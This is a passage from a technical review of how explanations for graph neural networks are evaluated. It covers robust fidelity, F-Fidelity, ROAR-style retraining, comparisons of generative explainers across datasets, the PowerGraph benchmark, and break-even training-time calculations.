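ProxyExplainer scores highest on all six datasets, but its margins on Fluoride-Carbonyl and BA-2Motifs are smaller than the spread between runs. On Mutag, its average precision was 0.756. Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking, so its highest-ranked bonds still included mistakes.

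Chen and colleagues also measured how far three kinds of graph lie from the original data, using the same three MMD distances as the D4Explainer paper. On Mutag, the distances added up to 1.032 for the correct explanations alone, 0.813 for PGExplainer's explanations and 0.317 for the proxy graphs. On Alkane-Carbonyl, the totals were 1.479, 1.123 and 0.237. Even a perfect explanation is therefore an unusual graph, and a perfect explainer would give f inputs further from its training data than PGExplainer does.

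However, this design can reward a wrong explanation, because the proxy graph includes an altered copy of everything outside the explanation, and training makes the proxy graph resemble the original. If the explainer picks an irrelevant ring, the variational autoencoder may reproduce the nitro group from the leftover part. f will then still predict "mutagenic", and the ring will score well as an explanation. Random alterations make this less likely, and the AUC results suggest that it doesn't happen often on these datasets, but the method doesn't rule it out.

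### Robust fidelity: remove a little at a time

Zheng and colleagues keep the original f and make only small changes to the original graph. For their robust remove score, they delete each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ and leave everything else in place. For their robust keep score, they keep the whole explanation and retain each other edge with probability α₂. Each score is the average drop in the label's probability over 50 random samples.

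These are the ordinary fidelity scores when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. The recommended values are α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9. At these values, the keep score for a molecule with 30 bonds and a two-bond explanation uses graphs with about 27 bonds instead of two.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the difference between the two robust scores ranks explanations correctly in an idealised setting with large graphs. They assume that f is less reliable on less typical graphs, and that it agrees with the best possible classifier with probability (1/(d + 1))^δ on a graph that differs by d edges from the nearest typical graph. At δ = 0.5, this probability is 0.50 for a graph three edges away and 0.19 for one 28 edges away.

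To test the scores in practice, they started from the correct motif, deleted some of its edges and added irrelevant ones, and checked whether each score got steadily worse as the explanation moved further from the motif. The table gives each score's rank correlation with this distance. The ideal is −1 for the remove score and +1 for the keep score.

| Base model and dataset | Remove, ordinary | Remove, robust | Keep, ordinary | Keep, robust |
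|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, Mutag | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Mutag | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

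The robust scores are almost perfect in seven of the eight cases, while the ordinary scores often have the wrong sign. With the GIN on Tree-Grid, both kinds of score rank the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this type of network generalises poorly to node classification, but the GIN had 97% test accuracy on that dataset. It may instead have learned to recognise something other than the complete grid, so the answer key could be wrong about what f relies on even if the scores reflect it correctly.

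The test also depends on keeping the changes small. On Tree-Cycles, once α₁ exceeded 0.2, the robust remove score began to rank worse explanations above better ones. Zheng and colleagues found good settings by comparing scores with known motifs, which a user with new data couldn't do.

Small changes also produce small scores. With α₁ = 0.1, both bonds of a nitro group survive in 81% of samples, so the robust remove score is only about 0.14 even if losing either bond lowers the probability of "mutagenic" by 0.75. When Chen and colleagues used the robust scores on Mutag, ProxyExplainer's remove score was 0.040 and PGExplainer's was 0.034, with a spread of 0.011 between PGExplainer's runs. Their keep scores were 0.145 and 0.148, so the two explainers differed little on either score despite the large gap in their AUCs.

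The robust scores also don't discourage padding an explanation with irrelevant bonds. The extra bonds don't change how often the nitro group loses a bond, and they keep more of the graph intact in the keep test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the complete graph still gets a trivially optimal score and that their metrics cannot solve this.

Robust fidelity is slower to compute than ordinary fidelity because it runs f many times. On Mutag, scoring the correct explanations with a GCN took 302 seconds instead of 57, still far less time than repeated fine-tuning takes.

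### F-Fidelity: one fine-tuning run for every explainer

A model may be unreliable even after small changes to its input. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) therefore combine robust fidelity with fine-tuning in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model once, on inputs with parts removed at random rather than chosen using explanations, and use that copy to score every explainer.

Random masks don't reveal a graph's label, which avoids a problem with ROAR, the image method on which GInX-Eval builds. ROAR retrains the model on inputs from which an explainer has removed the most important parts, and the pattern of missing parts can reveal the label. Suppose an explainer removes ring bonds from mutagenic molecules and bonds to hydrogen from the others. A retrained model could learn to classify molecules by which bonds are missing. Its accuracy would stay high, and the explainer would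 score badly even if the removed bonds had been important.

F-Fidelity also limits how much of the input it removes during scoring to a fraction β, the amount the model was trained to handle losing. By default, it removes half of the explanation, up to 10% of the whole input. For a molecule with 30 bonds, the limit would be three bonds, so a two-bond explanation would lose one and a ten-bond explanation would lose three.

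The limit is also useful because it makes padding lower the remove score. If the explanation is exactly the nitro group, every sample breaks the group, but if it is the entire molecule, the three deleted bonds include one from the group only 19% of the time. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the remove score rises until the explanation includes all the most important elements, and falls once it is large enough for irrelevant ones to dilute the removals. They confirmed the pattern on images of digits, though the turning points were smoother than in theory. A user could therefore estimate the right size for an explanation by finding where the score stops rising.

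Their experiments cover images, time series and text, but not graphs. For the CIFAR-100 images, they added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from two methods and checked whether each metric's remove score ranked the noisier versions lower, with −1 as a perfect result.

| Explainer | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
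| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

With Grad-CAM, ROAR ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. GInX-Eval could have the same problem, although images and graphs may behave differently. F-Fidelity was the only metric whose correlation had the right sign, and it was still far from perfect. On another image dataset, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds to compare two explainers, while ROAR took 7,378, and the gap grows with each extra explainer.

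Fine-tuning made a large difference on CIFAR-100 because the original network was sensitive to masking. Masking a random 10% of an image cut the network's accuracy from 73% to 42%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%. Text models were more robust, and ordinary fidelity worked nearly as well for them. Zheng and colleagues suggest running this masking test first to see whether ordinary fidelity is good enough. The test would be just as easy to run on graphs.

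The objection to GInX-Eval also applies here, but less strongly. The fine-tuned copy is still a different model, and its predictions agree less with the original's as β increases. One image network lost 3 points of accuracy on complete images after fine-tuning. But the copy is the same for every explainer, and its training never removes the suspected explanation from every graph, so it is less likely to start relying on other evidence.

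### Metrics from 2025 and 2026

The Extension Sufficiency Test for self-explaining networks resembles the robust keep score, but it rejects an explanation if even one prediction changes, whereas robust fidelity averages the results. The newer test is therefore better at catching rare failures but more sensitive to a single odd graph.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes judging explanations by how well they support generalisation to unfamiliar data. It also reports the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of the remove score and one minus the keep score. With equal weights, a remove score of 0.75 and a keep score of 0.05 give 0.84. An explanation that does well on only one of the two scores is less likely to get a high combined score, but both scores are still computed on graphs with parts removed.

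*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) leaves sparsity out of its framework because rewarding short explanations can favour ones that omit something the model uses. It also warns against comparing changes in output across different models. A fall in predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.60 is larger than one from 0.60 to 0.40, but with two classes only the smaller fall changes the predicted label. This matters when researchers compare a self-explaining network such as GSAT with a post-hoc explainer applied to another model.

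In their 2026 study of self-explaining networks, Tai and colleagues report fidelity but base their main conclusions on explanation AUC. They say that fidelity may introduce a distribution shift and that the keep score favours explanations with redundant edges. AUC doesn't require running the model on altered graphs, so it avoids both problems but can't test faithfulness.

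## How the methods compare on faithfulness, speed and unseen graphs

Generative explainers produce different kinds of output, so any single ranking compares methods that do different jobs. The table below compares the main ones, along with Gem, OrphicX and an explainer based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Chen and colleagues include in their survey of generative explainers. Gem is a factual explainer that trains a variational autoencoder to match reference explanations. OrphicX uses the same kind of autoencoder but looks for hidden factors that cause the prediction. The GAN-based explainer trains one network to produce explanations and a second to distinguish them from reference explanations.

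| Method | What it generates | Limit on size | Base model fixed? | Can it add edges? | Does it represent dependence between edges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | Edge scores | Size penalty, then a chosen number of top edges | Yes | No | No |
| GSAT | Keep probabilities for edges or nodes | KL penalty, then a chosen number of top edges | No | No | Only when it scores nodes, for edges that share a node |
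| IB-subgraph | Node scores | Estimated mutual information | No | No | Partly, through a loss that favours neighbouring nodes |
| Gem | Edge scores | Size constraint | Yes | No | Only through a shared random vector |
| OrphicX | Edge scores | Size and variational constraints | Yes | No | Only through a shared random vector |
| GAN-based explainer | Edge scores | None | Yes | No | No |
| RC-Explainer | Sequence of edges | Chosen number of edges | Yes | No | Yes |
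| RG-Explainer | Connected subgraph | Size penalty and learned stop | Yes | No | Yes |
| GFlowExplainer | Connected subgraph | Learned stop, at most 20 nodes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CLEAR | Counterfactual graph | Distance from the input | Yes | Yes | Only through a shared random vector |
| D4Explainer | Counterfactual graph or class pattern | Distance from the input, or a chosen number of nodes | Yes | Yes | Only through a shared noisy graph |
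| XGNN | Class pattern | Maximum number of nodes | Yes | No input graph | Yes |
| GNNInterpreter | Class pattern | Maximum number of nodes and an edge penalty | Yes | No input graph | Not once training ends |

The GAN-based explainer can depend heavily on its reference explanations. In *Reliable and Faithful Generative Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compute these by masking one edge at a time and measuring how much f's prediction changes, so the generator learns to imitate a simple form of occlusion. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, masking any single bond barely changes the prediction, so the reference explanation would give all four nitrogen–oxygen bonds low scores.

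Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this first version lacks fidelity and is unreliable on real-world data. Their second version, ACGAN-GNNExplainer, also gives the generator the label that f predicted, and trains the second network to predict a label for each explanation. They say Gem and OrphicX also have trouble staying accurate on real-world data.

### Twelve explainers on five datasets

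Chen and colleagues compared five generative explainers with seven others. The generative ones were PGExplainer, GSAT, RC-Explainer, D4Explainer and GraphCFE, which is CLEAR without its causal component. The others were GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer, SubgraphX, Occlusion and three gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM. The base model was a graph transformer for the real-world datasets and a GIN for the synthetic ones.

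| Dataset | Accuracy of base model | Faithfulness results |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-75sp | 0.96 | Generative methods lead across the board |
| Mutag | 0.94 | Grad-CAM and Occlusion lead, with RC-Explainer, GraphCFE and GSAT close behind |
| BA-2Motifs | 1.00 | Same as Mutag |
| BBBP | 0.92 | The two groups are similar |
| BAMultiShapes | 0.71 | The two groups are similar |

They conclude that generative methods generally do at least as well as the others. But generative methods clearly lead on only one dataset, and methods that need no training lead on two others. GInX-Eval, which fine-tunes the model before scoring, also found no general advantage for generative methods.

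The faithfulness score is a coarse version of the keep score. An explanation counts as faithful if f is right on both the full graph and the explanation, or wrong on both. With two equally common classes, an explainer that always returned a fragment that f labels "nonmutagenic" would score about 0.5 without explaining anything. With ten digits, f could label a 4 as a 9 on the full graph and as a 7 on the explanation, and the explanation would still count as faithful.

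The averages cover only explanations with fewer than 20 edges. Under this limit, an explanation can keep almost a third of an average Mutag molecule but less than 4% of an average MNIST graph. The one clear advantage of generative methods therefore comes from the smallest fragments, where f's output is probably least reliable.

### How the set-up affects the ranking

Chen and colleagues define an explanation as weights on the edges of the input graph so that they can treat all the methods alike. This definition suits PGExplainer, which produces such weights, but not D4Explainer. They trained a factual version of D4Explainer and discarded every edge it had added, so the comparison leaves out its main advantage.

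GraphCFE produces a counterfactual graph. The survey treats the original edges missing from that graph as the explanation, gives each a weight of 1, and checks whether f predicts the same label from those edges alone. But if GraphCFE changes the label by cutting one bond in each of two nitro groups, the explanation is only those two bonds and contains no complete nitro group. If it changes the label only by adding edges, the explanation is empty.

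GSAT's masks describe its own classifier, so scoring them on a separately trained base model would test whether the same edges matter to both networks. RC-Explainer has an advantage here, as it did in its own paper, because its reward includes a bonus for keeping the label.

### Results across base models

The type of base model also affects how well explainers do. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Longa, Azzolin and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight types of graph neural network and six datasets. In graph classification, GCNs were the easiest to explain overall and GINs the hardest, on both plausibility and fidelity. They suggest this may be because researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCNs. If so, an explainer's score on a GCN may be a poor guide to its performance on other networks.

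RG-Explainer was the only method in their generation-based group, because they classed PGExplainer as perturbation-based. The generation-based group ranked first on fidelity, and the perturbation-based group ranked first on plausibility. But SubgraphX, a perturbation-based search method that fits each graph separately, had the best average rank of any single explainer on both measures. RG-Explainer therefore seems to have come first in the group comparison on fidelity because weaker methods lowered the perturbation-based group's average.

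Two scoring choices limit what these rankings mean. For each combination of dataset, base model and explainer, Longa and colleagues kept only the class with the highest score. An explainer that scores 0.95 on one class and 0.30 on the other therefore ranks above one that scores 0.80 on both. They also turned edge scores into node scores by averaging over each node's edges. A node with one edge scored 1 and three scored 0 gets 0.25, while a node whose only edge scores 1 gets 1. This penalises edge-based explainers at well-connected nodes, yet those explainers still did better than node-based ones in graph classification.

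All the scores come from graphs used to train the base model, so the study by Longa and colleagues doesn't test how well generative explainers handle unseen graphs. They defend using training graphs by arguing that explanations should identify what the model learned, including patterns that don't carry over to new data.

### PowerGraph: finding the lines that fail

*PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara et al., 2024) is a benchmark built from simulated failures in electrical grids. Nodes are the points where power enters or leaves the grid, and edges are transmission lines and transformers. Each graph describes a grid's operating condition, with one or more failed lines removed. A physics-based simulator computes whether further lines trip and whether customers lose power. When both happen, those further lines are the correct explanation.

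Three of the ten explainers in the benchmark are generative: GSAT, D4Explainer and RCExplainer. For RCExplainer, the paper describes the reinforcement-learning method by Wang and colleagues but cites an unrelated method by Bajaj and colleagues.

GSAT was clearly the best at finding the tripped lines in the two grids with enough examples. Its balanced accuracy was 0.9 on IEEE24, a standard test grid with 24 nodes, and almost 0.8 on a model of the UK grid. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of tripped lines that the explanation includes and the share of other lines that it leaves out. Random guessing gives about 0.5.

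The score of 0.9 on IEEE24 is close to the maximum of about 0.92. Each explanation contains eight lines, but on average only 2.4 of the grid's 38 lines trip, so even a perfect ranking would include five or six wrong lines. On the UK grid, a perfect ranking could reach 0.98, and GSAT's score of 0.8 means it found roughly two thirds of the tripped lines.

No method found the tripped lines in the other two grids, IEEE39 and IEEE118. The benchmark had only 154 graphs to explain for IEEE39 and 11 for IEEE118, so these results are weak evidence about the explainers.

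The methods rank differently on the remove score. Two gradient-based methods, Saliency and Integrated Gradients, were the most faithful on the three IEEE grids, although their explanations contained none of the tripped lines. Occlusion and Grad-CAM did well on the UK grid. According to Varbella and colleagues, only GSAT's explanations were both accurate and faithful.

The tripped lines had little effect on f's prediction in three of the four grids. These lines trip after the moment the input graph describes, so they are part of what f has to predict, and f may base its prediction on other signs of danger, such as voltages. An explainer that misses the tripped lines may therefore still be faithful to f. The answer key is useful for showing a grid operator which lines are vulnerable, but it is a weak test of whether an explainer is faithful to f.

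### When training pays for itself

Chen and colleagues also measured how long each generative method takes to train. The table gives times in seconds on one Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | GSAT | D4Explainer | GraphCFE | RC-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 11.6 | 23.1 | 475.3 | 320.9 | 194.0 |
| BAMultiShapes | 17.2 | 20.0 | 309.3 | 211.8 | 251.0 |
| BBBP | 26.0 | – | 385.6 | 1,350.0 | 303.4 |
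| MNIST-75sp | 28.6 | 41.4 | 934.6 | 929.5 | 3,271.0 |
| Mutag | 27.7 | 79.8 | 253.1 | – | 434.6 |
| Mean | 22.2 | 41.1 | 471.6 | 703.1 | 890.8 |

RC-Explainer has the highest mean time only because of MNIST, whose graphs have about nine times as many edges as Mutag's. Without MNIST, its mean falls to 296 seconds, below D4Explainer's 356. The means for GSAT and GraphCFE cover only four datasets each. PGExplainer took almost the same time on MNIST's 70,000 graphs as on Mutag's 2,951, so the amount of training per graph must have differed between datasets.

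Training pays for itself once the time saved on each graph adds up to the training time:

number of graphs = training time / (per-instance explainer's time per graph − generative explainer's time per graph)

Wang and colleagues measured the time per graph in their RC-Explainer experiments. They don't give a unit, but the figures are presumably in seconds.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | GNNExplainer | PGM-Explainer | PGExplainer | RC-Explainer |
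|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.010 | 2.57 | 1.19 | 0.026 | 0.680 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 0.008 | 2.14 | 64.2 | 0.021 | 23.8 |
| Visual Genome | 0.015 | 2.71 | 1.58 | 0.028 | 0.339 |

On Mutagenicity, PGExplainer takes 2.54 seconds less per molecule than GNNExplainer, so it makes up for its 27.7 seconds of training after about 11 molecules. RC-Explainer takes 1.89 seconds less per molecule than GNNExplainer and makes up for its training time after about 230. Explaining all 4,337 molecules would take about 3.1 hours with GNNExplainer, 56 minutes with RC-Explainer and a little over two minutes with PGExplainer, including training.

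On REDDIT, RC-Explainer takes about 22 seconds longer than GNNExplainer to produce each explanation, so it never makes up for its training time. PGExplainer, which scores each edge only once, remains fast.

These break-even points are rough because the training times and the times per graph come from different papers and different hardware. The largest uncertainty is GNNExplainer's speed, which was 2.57 seconds per molecule here, 0.41 seconds in the original PGExplainer paper and 0.016 seconds in the GFlowExplainer paper. In the GFlowExplainer paper, PGExplainer was only 2 milliseconds faster per molecule, so it would need about 14,000 molecules instead of 11 to make up for 27.7 seconds of training. A new base model also requires retraining the explainer, so a team that often updates its model may never break even.

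Whether a trained explainer saves time also depends on the method it is compared with. Grad-CAM needs no training and is faster than PGExplainer on all three datasets, so PGExplainer takes longer in total however many graphs it explains. Speed is a good reason to choose a trained explainer over GNNExplainer or PGM-Explainer, but choosing one over Grad-CAM requires another reason, such as better explanations. Wang and colleagues found a modest advantage of this kind on Mutagenicity. When explanations kept 10% of the edges, f gave the original label to 67% of PGExplainer's explanations and 61% of Grad-CAM's. On Visual Genome, Grad-CAM did much better than PGExplainer.

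### The gap between seen and unseen graphs

Chen and colleagues conclude that generative explainers generalise better than other explainers. They set aside a random 10% of each dataset as unseen graphs, trained the base model and the generative explainers on the rest, and compared each explainer's scores on seen and unseen graphs. The gap between the two scores was generally smaller for generative methods on the three datasets tested.

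An explainer can have a small gap between its scores on seen and unseen graphs and still explain both poorly. One that picks edges at random might score 0.50 on both, a gap of zero. Another that scores 0.95 on seen graphs and 0.90 on unseen ones has a gap of 0.05, so it looks worse on this measure even though it explains unseen graphs far better.

It is also unclear what the gap measures. According to the survey's text, the seen score comes from a test portion of the seen data, but according to the figure caption, it comes from data seen during training. If the text is right, the explainer trained on neither the seen test data nor the unseen data. Both are random samples from the same dataset, so the expected gap would be zero for every method, and any difference would be due to chance.

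The comparison with per-instance explainers is even harder to interpret. GNNExplainer has no training set to overfit, so a gap in its scores between graphs f trained on and unseen graphs can come only from chance or from f behaving differently on the two sets.

Chance may also affect the two groups differently, because the survey used only 100 seen graphs for the non-generative methods. If an explainer's true score on Mutag were 0.80 on both seen and unseen graphs, the gap in a single run with 100 seen and 295 unseen graphs would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With 266 seen graphs (10% of the seen data), it would be about 3.4 points. Averaging over five random seeds reduces both figures, but the non-generative methods would still tend to show larger gaps.

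Even a perfect version of this test would cover only familiar kinds of graph, because a random split puts the same motifs, graph sizes and atom types in both the training and test sets. PGExplainer and GFlowExplainer passed similar tests in their original papers, but those tests had the same limitation. A chemist is more likely to want explanations for a new family of compounds, which may differ from the training molecules in all of these ways.

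### Tests with a shift in the data

Papers on graph explainers often use "distribution shift" to mean the difference between complete graphs and the altered graphs that an explainer passes to f, rather than a change between training and test graphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* uses the term this way when it lists D4Explainer and ProxyExplainer among the responses to distribution shift. A method can reduce that difference and still fail on a new family of molecules. Spurious-Motif changes the data between training and testing, and GSAT misclassified nearly half of the test graphs when it used the same type of network as DIR.

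*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* also tests on shifted data. It sorts molecules by a property such as weight, divides them into four groups of similar size, and trains on one group at a time. Its Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) measures whether explanations from that group help a network classify the others:

1. Train a network on one group and run an explainer on it.
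2. Mark the top 30% of nodes in each graph, and find the connected fragment that appears most often among them.
3. Mark every occurrence of that fragment in the training graphs.
4. Train a new network with a penalty for being sensitive to unmarked nodes.
5. Compare its accuracy on each of the other groups with that of an ordinary network.

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the EGS is 5%. The study trained 11,200 networks and tested eight explainers, of which only PGExplainer is generative. On Mutag molecules grouped by weight, most explainers improved accuracy on the other groups, but by much less than the correct explanations did.

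On a synthetic dataset whose motif is a triangle, many explainers scored zero. Their most common fragment was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in the graphs, so the procedure marked every node as important and the penalty had no effect. PGExplainer and Saliency were exceptions, with gains for three of the four groups.

These zeros show that the score depends heavily on step 2, which reduces all of an explainer's output to one fragment. A method could explain each graph well and still score zero because its most common fragment is too generic. The base model also affects the results. With a GIN, even the correct explanations lowered accuracy in two cases on Fluoride-Carbonyl, a dataset of molecules.

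The published scores are also likely to be too high, because each is the best result among the three groups left out of training. If explanations had no effect and the three results varied independently with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of them would average 1.7%. With correct explanations and a graph attention network, a quarter of the 32 main results are below 1.7%, although others reach about 10%.

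EGS tests whether explanations can help train a network that performs well on new kinds of data. A test of the explainer itself would keep f and the trained explainer fixed, run them on heavier molecules than either was trained on, and measure how faithful the explanations remain.
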